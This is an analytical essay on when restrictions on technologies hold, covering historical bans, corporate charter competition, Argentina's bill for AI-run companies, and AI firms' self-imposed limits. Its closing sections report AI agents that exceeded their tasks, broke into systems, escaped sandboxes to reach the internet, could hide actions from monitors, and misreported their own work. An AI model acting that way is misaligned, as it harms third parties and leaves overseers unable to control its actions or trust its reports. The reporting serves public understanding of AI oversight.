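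The first court sentences were mild, and the protests then spread beyond east Kent, according to *Swing, Swing Redivivus, or Something after Swing*. A new government took a harder line from November 1830. University of Warwick's *Captain Swing* attributes the government's wide public support to its promise of political reform. The army put down the riots, and courts passed 252 death sentences. The authorities carried out 19 and transported nearly 500 people to Australia, according to Bristol Radical History Group's *Tolpuddle and Swing*.

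The riots may still have slowed the spread of machines. A 2017 discussion paper, an earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that farmers in the riot areas adopted new technology more slowly for decades, and that patenting slowed there too. The published article does not repeat this finding, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, the fear of another riot did more for the labourers than any statute. Unlike people who fear for their jobs today, the labourers could not vote, while the farmers and landowners who gained from the machines had plenty of influence over Parliament.

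### A man with a red flag

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited steam engines on public roads to four miles an hour, and two in towns. Each needed a crew of three, one of whom had to walk 60 yards in front with a red flag. People feared that the engines would frighten horses and ruin the roads. An 1878 law dropped the general requirement for a flag but still required someone to walk ahead.

These rules were a minor burden at first, because steam engines on roads were slow anyway and railways carried most long-distance traffic. The burden grew after German engineers built light petrol cars in the mid-1880s. By 1895 rich British enthusiasts were importing them and ignoring the law. Evelyn Ellis drove from Hampshire to his home near Windsor that summer with nobody walking ahead, and the police did not prosecute him. In January 1896 a court in Kent fined Walter Arnold for driving at eight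 miles an hour. Parliament exempted light vehicles later that year and raised their limit to 14 miles an hour. The rules had lasted 31 years, but light petrol cars had existed for only about ten of them.

### Weapons that one side kept

Biological weapons frightened governments because an epidemic could spread to their own soldiers and civilians. The United States ended its programme in 1969. President Richard Nixon's advisers saw little use for germs in a country with nuclear weapons, and they didn't want to advertise a cheap weapon to poorer states. A treaty banning the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons came into force in 1975. Nearly every country has since joined it, though it provides for no routine inspections.

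The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme to tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the government blamed on contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992. Korzekwa cites the programme as the best example of a government secretly doing something widely considered unethical.

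Even so, the treaty has survived for half a century, and no government openly claims a right to these weapons. Most members gave up little by obeying. The Soviet leaders thought they could gain from cheating, suspected that the Americans were doing it too, and could hide it.

### Cloned children

Dozens of countries banned the cloning of children after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. People feared for the health of cloned children and objected to manufacturing copies of human beings. The United Nations agreed only on a non-binding declaration in 2005, and the United States has no federal ban. Yet nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. Grace considers human cloning economically valuable and finds it remarkable that countries have left it alone without explicitly coordinating.

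The ban on human cloning has lasted nearly thirty years, but nobody has yet stood to make large profits by breaking it. It isn't clear who would pay much to clone a person. Infertile couples can use donated eggs or sperm. Dolly the sheep was the only live birth from 277 attempts, and few parents or doctors would accept such odds. Companies do clone pet dogs and polo ponies, however, so some customers will pay once the procedure works well enough. Researchers in China cloned monkeys in 2017, which makes a safer method for humans more plausible.

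In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists around the world condemned his work, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. China could instead have treated the work as a national advantage.

### Modified crops in Europe

European voters worried that genetically modified (GM) crops might harm their health or the environment and give a few companies control over seeds. EU governments stopped approving new GM crops in 1998. A World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that the long delay had broken trade rules. In 2015 the EU let each country opt out of growing GM crops that the EU had authorised, and 17 countries did so for their whole territory. Most European farmers still don't grow GM crops. The only one grown commercially in the EU is an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

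This restriction was costly. The agricultural economists Klümper and Qaim reviewed 147 studies in 2014 and found that GM crops had raised farmers' profits by 68% on average, though by less in rich countries than in poor ones. Europe kept its restriction on growing GM crops but reduced the cost by continuing to import GM soybeans, which its farmers feed to pigs and chickens.

The EU has since begun to relax its rules for gene editing, which can change a plant without adding genes from another species. The EU's top court decided in 2018 that the GM rules covered gene-edited plants. In December 2025 negotiators for EU governments and the European Parliament agreed to exempt these plants from most of the rules if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes. Plants edited to survive weedkillers would stay under the old rules. Supporters argued that European breeders were falling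 behind and that farmers needed drought-tolerant crops.

### Comparing the seven cases

The last column shows whether each restriction held once keeping it had become costly.

| Restriction | Cost of keeping it | In law | In practice | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese gun controls, 1607–1850s | Low until 1853 | Given up after foreign warships came | Guns stayed in use in villages | No, once costly |
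| Ottoman printing ban, 1480s–1727 | Unclear | May never have existed | Few presses, perhaps for lack of demand | Impossible to tell |
| English ban on gig mills, 1552–1809 | High by about 1800 | Repealed | Often ignored | No |
| British Locomotive Acts, 1865–1896 | Low until light cars | Repealed for light cars | Openly broken by 1895 | No |
| Biological weapons treaty, since 1975 | Low for most states | In force | Mostly obeyed, with a huge Soviet breach | Partly |
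| Bans on cloning children, since the 1990s | Low so far | In force in many countries | No confirmed breach | Yes, but barely tested |
| EU limits on growing GM crops, since 1998 | Moderate | In force, with looser rules agreed for gene editing | Obeyed, while imports continue | Yes, so far |

Only the European limits on GM crops clearly held despite a noticeable cost, which Europe reduced by importing feed. The Swing rioters aren't in the table because they never had a law to defend. Their attempt at a ban ended within about two years, though it may have had a lasting effect on how quickly farmers bought machines.

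### When does restraint last?

A technology is easier to hold back when few people can make money from it, as with cloning children. Korzekwa's three technologies would have benefited mainly the public, so no single company had a strong reason to fight for them. GM crops are an exception, because seed companies had a great deal to gain in Europe and fought hard. They lost partly because supermarkets removed GM ingredients to please their customers, and farmers had little reason to grow food they couldn't sell.

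A substitute also helps a ban hold, but only while it remains nearly as good and as cheap as the banned technology. Infertile couples have donated eggs, and countries with nuclear weapons have little need for anthrax. But British farmers bought threshing machines even though they could hire men with flails who badly needed the work, and people bought cars even though they could have kept using horses.

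A ban can fail even when only a few laboratories or governments can produce the technology. Having few producers should make it easier for them to watch each other and agree on terms, but each one is also more likely to be powerful enough to cheat without much fear of punishment. One of the few states able to build a large germ-weapons programme did so within years of signing the treaty. By contrast, thousands of European farmers could have planted GM seed and didn't.

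Inspectors can identify a GM plant with a laboratory test, which makes the European rules easier to enforce. Violations of the Locomotive Acts were also easy to see, since anyone could notice a car without a man walking in front of it, but the Acts still failed. Drivers like Ellis wanted to be seen, because each trip made the law look more foolish. Biological weapons remain rare even though they are much easier to hide than cars or GM plants.

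Military rivals put the most pressure on restrictions in these cases. Japan gave up its gun policy when foreign warships arrived, and Russia stopped resisting railways after the Crimean War. But the United States gave up biological weapons during the Cold War because it thought they would add little to its strength, and Parliament dropped the Locomotive Acts without foreign military pressure.

The gig mill, the threshing machine and the motor car were also alike in that the people who profited from them had influence over Parliament. Mill owners, farmers and rich motorists kept most of the gain, while labourers or other road users suffered much of the harm. Whether a ban holds may therefore depend less on the size of the profit than on who gets it.

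Officials' incentives can work in the opposite direction. Korzekwa observes that regulators get the blame if they approve something that goes wrong, but little credit if it goes well, so they tend to refuse. This incentive matters when a company needs permission before it starts, as with a nuclear plant or a medical trial, but not when people can buy the technology without anyone's approval, as with a threshing machine.

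### The cases nobody recorded

Seven famous cases are not a representative sample of feared technologies. Maas thinks people underestimate how often technologies are restrained, because histories cover weapons that were widely built in much more detail than weapons that nobody built. Suppose people had feared 1,000 technologies and held back 200 of them. If historians recorded 10% of those 200 and 60% of the other 800, they would know of 500 technologies, 20 of them restrained, and would estimate the rate of restraint at 4% instead of the true 20%.

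Researchers who look for restraint face the opposite problem. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* finds its cases by brainstorming, asking people and reading related work. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but it can't show how often restraint happens. Maas's 160 candidates don't give a success rate either, because nobody knows how many comparable technologies people wanted to stop but couldn't.

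The project also counts only restraint by people who worried about harm that wouldn't directly affect them. A shogun who feared armed peasants wouldn't count, nor would voters who refuse to let AI systems own property because they fear for their own power. Self-protection takes less virtue than the restraint the project counts. The definition fits firms better, since each firm bears only a small part of any danger it creates.

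One could also object that the older cases come from a less competitive world. Maas argues in *No True Scotland*, an essay on his newsletter criticalmaas, that they should still count as evidence of which technological paths are possible. They show that a society could go without a technology for centuries, but Japan could do so partly because few foreign powers could threaten it from across the ocean. Dafoe's argument suggests that fewer societies have such protection today, so the cloning and GM cases deserve more weight.

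### AI ownership and AI use

A ban on AI systems owning property meets most of the conditions for lasting restraint. A company gains little if its AI system owns a warehouse, because the company can own the warehouse itself and let the system run it, and no army needs its machines to own property. Only legislatures and courts can create legal personality, so a ban has few actors to restrain. To enforce its ownership, an AI system would have to appear in a land register or before a judge, where officials could see it, although it could avoid this by having a human hold the property in name.

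Using AI systems to make decisions meets almost none of these conditions. A firm that uses them keeps the gain, and its alternative is a human manager who costs more and doesn't improve from year to year. Millions of firms can buy the same systems. An inspector can see that a human signed an order, but not whether that person did more than accept the AI's recommendation. Armies also want faster decisions, whatever rules governments write for autonomous weapons.

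It may also be too late to restrain AI systems by preventing their development. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent innovation much more easily than they can stop an existing technology from spreading. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objects that AI pays off much sooner than nuclear power did, since a company can train and release a system within a year and probably break even a few years later. Maas likewise notes that past restraint was easier with technologies that took a long time to build and earned nothing during development. AI systems earn money at every stage, so each year of use funds better ones, and refusing them becomes more expensive.

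The conditions that protect a ban on AI systems owning property could also change. The Locomotive Acts survived for decades while they applied to slow steam engines, but failed soon after the invention of the car, which people badly wanted to drive. Bans on AI personhood now prohibit something few businesses want. They would face a similar test if a profitable kind of business appeared that worked only when the AI system, rather than the company behind it, owned the assets.

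## Can one country's ban survive another country's permission?

A ban on AI legal personality applies only in the state or country that passes it. If companies without human managers are profitable, founders can register them somewhere more permissive and sell to customers at home. The home country must then either accept the foreign company or turn it away and lose the business. American states faced the same choice over ordinary corporations in the late nineteenth century, and most gave up their own limits on them.

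### How New Jersey undid other states' limits

American legislators once limited the size of corporations. A New York law of 1811 let manufacturers incorporate with at most $100,000 of capital and for no more than 20 years. States also restricted corporations' purposes and usually barred them from owning shares in other corporations. They did this partly because people feared monopolies and employers' power over workers. Some compared the corporation, which can exist indefinitely, to the monasteries whose landholding the English Crown had restricted.

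American states normally let corporations from other states do business there, and the law of the state that charters a corporation governs its internal affairs, such as the powers of its directors. The Supreme Court held in 1869 that a state could exclude an out-of-state corporation or set conditions for its entry. Later rulings narrowed that power for companies that traded across state lines.

In 1889 New Jersey let its corporations buy shares in other corporations, so one company could control competitors across the country. A revision in 1896 removed most of the remaining limits. Each company paid New Jersey a registration fee and a yearly tax. Standard Oil put its businesses under a New Jersey company in 1899. U.S. Steel registered there in 1901 with about $1.4 billion of capital, 14,000 times New York's old limit. By 1902 Governor Franklin Murphy could boast that none of the state's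 income came directly from its people.

Other states wanted this revenue, or at least to stop losing companies. New York gave General Electric a special charter with similar freedoms in 1892, and Delaware copied New Jersey's law in 1899. In 1913 New Jersey's governor, Woodrow Wilson, signed laws that restricted holding companies again, and companies chose Delaware instead. New Jersey repealed most of the new restrictions within a few years, but it never won the business back. Delaware now gets more than a quarter of its general revenue from taxes and fees on the companies registered there.

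Justice Louis Brandeis told this history in his 1933 dissent in *Liggett v. Lee*. The Supreme Court had struck down part of a Florida tax that charged chain stores more if they operated in several counties, but Brandeis thought Florida was entitled to discourage large corporations. He described a race among states "not of diligence but of laxity." He argued that the leading industrial states had dropped their limits because they concluded that the limits were futile, since a company could escape them by incorporating elsewhere, and not because they had come to think the limits wrong.

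Brandeis was arguing for a particular result, and he may have underestimated how useful large companies had become once railways created a national market. But New Jersey's experience after 1913 supports him. When the state restored its limits on its own, it lost the revenue and changed very little. The federal government, whose laws covered the whole market, had more success. In 1911 the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil under national antitrust law, even though the company's New Jersey charter was valid.

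### Does competition between states lower standards?

The law professor William Cary argued in 1974 that Delaware attracts companies by favouring managers over shareholders. Ralph Winter, another law professor, replied in 1977 that competition between states improves the rules. He argued that investors would pay less for shares in badly governed companies, so managers who need capital have a reason to choose a state with good law.

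The evidence is mixed. Robert Daines found in 2001 that Delaware companies were worth about 5% more than similar companies elsewhere. Guhan Subramanian later found that the advantage applied only to smaller firms and had disappeared by the late 1990s. Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar doubt that states compete much for charters, because most earn little from them and make no serious effort to attract companies.

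Winter's argument applies to people who can choose whether to deal with a company. Shareholders can refuse to buy its shares, and a bank can charge it more interest. But if an AI-run company empties someone's bank account by mistake, that person had no say in where the founders registered the company. Competition could therefore produce excellent rules for investors in AI-run companies while leaving everyone else with poor ones.

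### What Argentina's bill would allow

Argentina hopes to attract AI businesses much as New Jersey attracted holding companies. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), officials have promised to leave AI unregulated, create "non-human corporations" and keep corporate tax low. On 29 May 2026, the government sent Congress a bill to replace the 1972 companies law. The bill's main advocate is Federico Sturzenegger, the minister of deregulation.

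The government's draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), would create two new forms of business. Under article 14, any type of company would become an "automated company" if it works through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation. Its founders would have to declare this in the bylaws and put the word "Automatizada" in its name. Like any other company, it could own property and sign contracts.

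An automated company would still need a human in charge. Under article 88, every company must have one or more human or juristic persons as managers, and if a manager is itself a company, article 92 requires it to appoint a human to do the job. Article 102 lets managers use AI systems to make decisions but keeps them responsible for configuring and supervising those systems.

Articles 258 to 265 cover decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, whose members hold digital tokens instead of ordinary shares. A DAO's rules run as software, usually on a blockchain, which is a record shared by many computers. This software, which the draft calls the protocol, could make some or all of the decisions and distribute the profits. A DAO would need at least one human legal representative for acts that require human involvement, and it would have to know who holds each token. If anti-money-laundering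 law required it to register with the authorities, a representative would also have to serve as its compliance officer.

The two forms differ in how much they expect from the humans involved:

| | Automated company | DAO |
|---|---|---|
| Required human | A manager, or someone acting for a corporate manager | A legal representative |
| The business itself | Pays debts and damages from its own assets | The same |
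| Owners | Risk only what they agreed to contribute | The same |
| Manager or representative | Pays for harm caused by their own fault | Pays only for deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of powers, or breaking the law, the rules or instructions |
| Promoter, who sets it up | No special rule | Owes the costs of forming it, until registration |

Suppose an automated company with $50,000 in assets causes $1 million in damage. Its victims can collect only $50,000 from the company. To get more, they must prove that a manager was at fault, perhaps for failing to supervise the system, or persuade a judge to hold the company's owners liable. Under Article 3, judges can do this when someone uses a company to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, even without proof of fraudulent intent, but they must apply the exception narrowly.

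The automated company is therefore run by AI but has a responsible human. A DAO comes closer to having no responsible human, because although its representative must sign where the law requires a human signature, these eight articles don't give that person the power to stop the software.

### Where the headlines went too far

The Next Web reported that AI agents could own a company "with no shareholders at all" and that a human would be liable for its debts. Article 1 of the draft requires at least one person to form a company and contribute to it, and the draft does not make AI systems persons. The rules for DAOs are less clear, since the promoter doesn't have to be a member and the founding document doesn't have to list any members. Even so, only identified holders could acquire tokens. The promoter's unlimited liability covers the cost of forming and registering the DAO and ends when registration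 is complete, so it wouldn't help anyone the DAO harms afterwards.

iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* reports that computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires read the text sent to the Senate as letting AI agents replace humans on company boards. Article 88 of the draft doesn't allow that. Either the government changed the wording before it filed the bill, or the scientists gave more weight to the bill's article that lets AI systems make management decisions.

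### Milei's answer to Harari

Harari warned that a company without humans would have nobody to punish. President Milei replied in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Oficina del Presidente, 2026), arguing that the more dangerous AI-run businesses are, the more important it is to give them legal personality, because the law can then tie identifiable assets to the danger.

Milei also found a contradiction in Harari's argument. Harari had said that an AI system doesn't fear prison, but also that it would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which would be its death. Milei replied that such a system would have more to lose than a human executive, so it would probably obey the law and avoid risks.

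That would follow only if the system cared about the survival of one particular company. A developer can run the same model in a hundred companies, and the failure of one wouldn't end the model. Limited liability also caps what a failure costs. Suppose an AI-run company with $1 million in assets can take a gamble with a 90% chance of earning $500,000 and a 10% chance of causing $20 million in damage. The company gains $350,000 on average, since it can't lose more than it has, while its victims lose an average of $1.9 million that nobody repays. Human managers face the same temptation, but they can go to prison if they break the law.

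Harari gave the example of the Dutch East India Company, and Milei answered that the company's power to wage war and govern territory came from the Dutch state. Milei also expected AI to make it easier to start a business, which would produce many small companies instead of a few dominant ones. But those companies could still depend on the same two or three AI models.

### The retreat in August

Sturzenegger defended the bill before the Senate's general legislation committee in June. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) lists the main objections as liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs. The Buenos Aires computer scientists added that nobody can yet guarantee that an AI system will follow its instructions in situations its developers didn't foresee. They also warned that people far removed from the consequences of automated decisions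 may spend less on supervising them.

On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, promised to make responsibility for automated companies "much more" solid by requiring someone answerable for each of them, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). The article calls this a radical change from a bill that had required no responsible human. But the May draft already required a manager and kept that manager responsible for AI decisions, so the change looks smaller than the headline suggests.

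Bullrich's wording also leaves a loophole. She spoke of physical, human control, but suggested that the managing body include at least one *juristic* person competent to control automated systems. A specialised firm could then fill that role for hundreds of companies. If article 92 stays in the bill, the firm would have to name a human for each company, but it might name the same employee for all of them.

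A rival bill in the Chamber of Deputies, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, is stricter. It would allow automated companies, but each would need a human living in Argentina who is responsible for the system's lawful operation and for the company's duties to the tax authorities, workers and consumers. If the post stayed empty for more than 30 days, managers and any owners who tolerated the vacancy would become personally liable for debts arising in that period. Larger or riskier companies would need insurance, and all would have to keep records of important automated decisions. The penalty is well chosen because it gives owners a reason to replace a human who leaves.

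The Argentine government's bill was still before the Senate in early October 2026. iProfesional's commentary *¿Puede una empresa dejar sus decisiones en manos de la inteligencia artificial?* described the reform as under debate in late October, and there is no sign that it had become law by December. The draft rules would take effect 180 days after publication, so nobody could register an automated company before the middle of 2027. The government softened its plan because of objections at home, before any other country had threatened to refuse Argentina's companies.

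### American laws for blockchain organisations

Some American states already offer something similar to Argentina's DAO. Vermont created a blockchain-based limited liability company in 2018. Wyoming's 2021 law went further and let founders choose an "algorithmically managed" company, as long as someone could still update the software. Tennessee followed in 2022 and Utah in 2023. Tennessee and Utah have also passed personhood bans, so a legislature can deny AI systems personhood and still compete to register the companies that AI systems run.

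The blockchain laws have attracted much less business than New Jersey's company law did. A DAO that registers must give up some anonymity and accept court jurisdiction, while an ordinary Delaware company can use the same software. An AI-run company with human owners is in a similar position, so Argentina's new company forms may attract few users unless they offer something that existing ones can't.

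Even Wyoming, which wanted to host decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), has used the power to refuse those formed elsewhere. Its 2021 act barred the secretary of state from authorising them to do business in the state as DAOs.

### How a country can refuse a foreign company

Most countries recognise a foreign company if it was validly formed under the law of the place where it is registered. The company can then own property and sue abroad, and its owners keep their limited liability there. Some countries, such as Germany, have traditionally applied their own law to any company actually run from within their borders, even if it was registered elsewhere.

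European law shows how much depends on whether a country recognizes companies formed in another. In the 1990s a Danish couple registered a company called Centros in Britain, which had no minimum capital for private companies, to avoid Denmark's minimum of 200,000 kroner. The company did no business in Britain. Denmark refused to register its Danish branch, but the European Court of Justice ruled in 1999 that it had to. Tens of thousands of entrepreneurs from other EU countries then formed British companies, and in 2008 Germany introduced its own type of company with a minimum capital of one euro.

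For almost two decades, Germany had to recognise British limited companies run from Germany. That obligation ended when Britain left the EU's single market at the end of 2020. A Munich court ruled in 2021 that such a company no longer counted as a British limited company in Germany, which exposed its owners to its debts. The British legal form lost its main advantage there without Britain having to change its law.

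A country could treat Argentina's automated companies in the same way. It could refuse to register their branches, stop them from owning land or using its courts, or ignore their limited liability. Removing limited liability is a strong threat against human owners. In 2023 a federal judge in California let the victims of a $55 million theft from the bZx DAO sue its token holders as partners personally liable for the loss. That threat would not work against a company with no members, so officials would have to seize its assets or stop banks and customers from dealing with it.

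Argentina's labels would help, since a foreign registrar could look for "Automatizada" or "DAO" in the name. But a company could avoid the first label by keeping one employee whose work is essential to its ordinary operation. It could also set up an ordinary subsidiary abroad, so a country that wanted to keep AI-run companies out would have to check who controls the parent company. Treaties may also limit a country's ability to refuse recognition. Germany, for example, recognises American companies under a 1954 treaty, wherever their managers work.

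The government's bill could make foreign regulators more suspicious. According to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the Argentine law firm Marval, the bill would let bylaws send company disputes to arbitration and apply foreign law to them. It would also bar public registries from restricting what the law allows. A foreign regulator that relied on Argentine officials to keep a company in order would find that those officials had limited powers.

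### When hosting stops paying

Suppose a country gains 2 units in fees, taxes and jobs by hosting AI-run companies. The companies cause 50 units of harm, spread evenly across 100 countries. The host suffers only 0.5 units of that harm, so it is better off hosting them, even though the total harm is 25 times what it gains from them.

Now suppose that markets which provide 80% of the host's gain refuse to recognise the companies. The host's gain falls to 0.4, less than its 0.5 share of the harm, and hosting no longer pays. The more profitable the business, the more markets have to refuse:

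| Host's gain if every market accepts | Share of that gain that refusals must remove |
|---|---|
| 1 | More than 50% |
| 2 | More than 75% |
| 5 | More than 90% |
| 10 | More than 95% |

The example assumes that refusing the companies doesn't reduce the harm they cause. That is reasonable for a danger that crosses borders, such as AI agents that break into computers abroad. But if the harm comes from dealing with customers, it might also fall by 80%, from 50 to 10, when 80% of the market refuses the companies. The host's share of the harm would then be only 0.1, and it would keep hosting for a gain of 0.4. The countries that refused would still have protected themselves.

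Refusing can also leave a country worse off. Suppose five large countries each provide a fifth of the host's gain, and each would save 0.3 by using the companies' cheap services. A country that accepts the companies while hosting continues saves 0.3 but suffers harm of 0.5, for a net loss of 0.2. A country that refuses loses the full 0.5 if too few others join it. If four refuse, hosting ends and nobody loses anything. Each country would therefore prefer a joint refusal, but is better off accepting the companies if it expects the others to accept them. The American states that Brandeis described had reached the point where each expected the others to give in.

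### What blacklists achieved

Governments have coordinated this kind of refusal against countries that helped criminals hide money. In 2000 the Financial Action Task Force, which rich countries had set up to fight money laundering, published a list of 15 countries and territories it considered uncooperative. Its members told their banks to take extra care with customers from those places. The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama changed their laws and came off the list within a year.

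Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, held out longer. It had licensed some 400 banks that existed only on paper, and Russia's central bank estimated that $70 billion had passed through them in 1998. The task force called for countermeasures against it in 2001. Nauru abolished the banks and came off the list in 2005. By late 2006 the task force had removed all 23 countries and territories from its list.

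The task force cannot fine a country, but its lists work because banks avoid customers who might get them into trouble with regulators in New York or London. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being on the milder "grey list" reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Argentina was on that list from 2011 to 2014, so its officials know the risk. AI-run companies would face similar pressure, because they need bank accounts and usually rent computing power from a few large firms.

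The blacklists were much less effective against powerful countries. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and asked thousands of firms around the world to set up companies for them. *Global Shell Games* (2014) reported that firms in tax havens were more likely to ask for proper identification than firms in rich countries, including the United States. The task force had never put the United States on its list. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring most small companies to report their real owners, but the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025. If Wyoming or Delaware became the main home of AI-run companies, other countries would have to threaten to restrict access to their markets, and few could afford to lose American business.

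## Do companies and armies keep their own limits on AI when rivals gain?

A company or an army can drop one of its own rules whenever its leaders choose, whereas a legislature needs a majority to remove a restriction. AI developers and armed forces also face their rivals directly. A developer that stops training for a year may lose its customers, and an army that refuses a faster weapon may lose a war. Their limits cover how powerful a model a company will train or sell and whether a weapon may pick its own target, and rarely concern property. In 2026, several of these limits began to hurt the organizations that kept them, which hasn't yet happened with any ban on AI personhood.

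### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for training and releasing increasingly dangerous models. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research institute GovAI. In the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic still described this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

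Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) called the policy "the voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks from AI systems". The main change, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), is that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy also has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". The new version relies on safety roadmaps and published risk reports, with some outside review.

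Anthropic said it wanted to keep what had worked, improve what hadn't, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Those aims explain the risk reports better than they explain the end of the pledge. The condition about competitors suggests another reason for ending it. If one developer pauses and the others continue, a less careful company may build the dangerous model anyway, and the developer that paused will have less influence over what happens next.

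But every developer can make this argument. In a close race nobody has a significant lead, so if all developers adopted Anthropic's condition, none would pause. They would be like the thousand firms that each hand their decisions to AI systems because the others will do so anyway.

The pledge lasted 29 months, and Anthropic never announced a pause under it. Like Colorado's first AI law, it was dropped because of the burden people expected it to impose, before it had imposed any. The weaker promise that replaced it may still be more useful than a strong one that Anthropic would have broken at the critical moment, because governments might have relied on the strong one. But the weaker promise is also easy to revise, and Anthropic issued four more versions between April and July 2026.

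### OpenAI stops training twice

OpenAI's own safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, require stronger safeguards during development once a model's capabilities reach a level called "Critical". In 2026 the company stopped parts of its training twice in three months. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its own research systems during the Hugging Face break-in, it shut down the service that ran code during training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a further reason for caution, preliminary evidence found on 7 August that a coming model, Astra, might be able to break into well-protected computer systems without human guidance.

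OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for more than two weeks. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports experts' estimate that investigating the break-in probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing power, not counting the cost of the pause. OpenAI also now uses about 20% more computing power for the activity it monitors, and will for as long as the monitoring continues.

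These restrictions would have helped a rival less than the word "pause" suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after the company tightened its rules for Astra on 7 August, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The August rules mostly moved researchers from one model to another. The July shutdown was more disruptive, since it sharply reduced all reinforcement learning while teams rebuilt their systems.

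OpenAI's September pause was broader and shorter. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* also reports that, shortly before this, OpenAI agents collecting data on US government websites had gone beyond their tasks and found developers' access keys on the Education Department's site. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models and stopped using them internally. It resumed both on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

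OpenAI checked its repairs by telling teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. The company fixed the flaws and cut the models off from the internet before it resumed training. It also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. A company can therefore keep a limit on its AI systems by giving more work to other AI systems.

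Outsiders know little about how well the repairs work. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026. One flaw they found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had since repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

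### A model that OpenAI didn't release

During the September pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October and build into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. In internal tests, the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

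The decision presumably cost OpenAI some revenue, though the company hasn't said how much. Its customers could keep using the earlier Astra model, and many would not have wanted an agent that misreports its work, so the decision was also partly in OpenAI's commercial interest. A model that customers loved and that was dangerous only to other people would be a harder test of whether a company keeps its own limits.

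It is also unclear whether the decision is permanent. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, describes the release as canceled, while Rai describes the plans for it as shelved. By December there was no sign of a new release date.

Anthropic stopped some of its own work too. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. Its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Only six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause, but it was evidently still willing to stop part of its training briefly after an accident, on terms it chose.

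### What the Pentagon requires of a weapon

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone switches it on. That person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The US Department of Defense set its own rules for such weapons in Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised them in January 2023.

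The 2023 directive requires the armed forces to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The armed forces must also test each weapon under realistic conditions and train the people who use it. Senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development begins and again before troops receive them.

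The directive doesn't require a human to approve each attack, and it sets no minimum for how much judgment is "appropriate". A commander might exercise that judgment by choosing where and when a weapon may search for enemy tanks. The exceptions to senior review cover much of what a commander would most want in a war. Some weapons don't need the review, such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it when there is an urgent military need.

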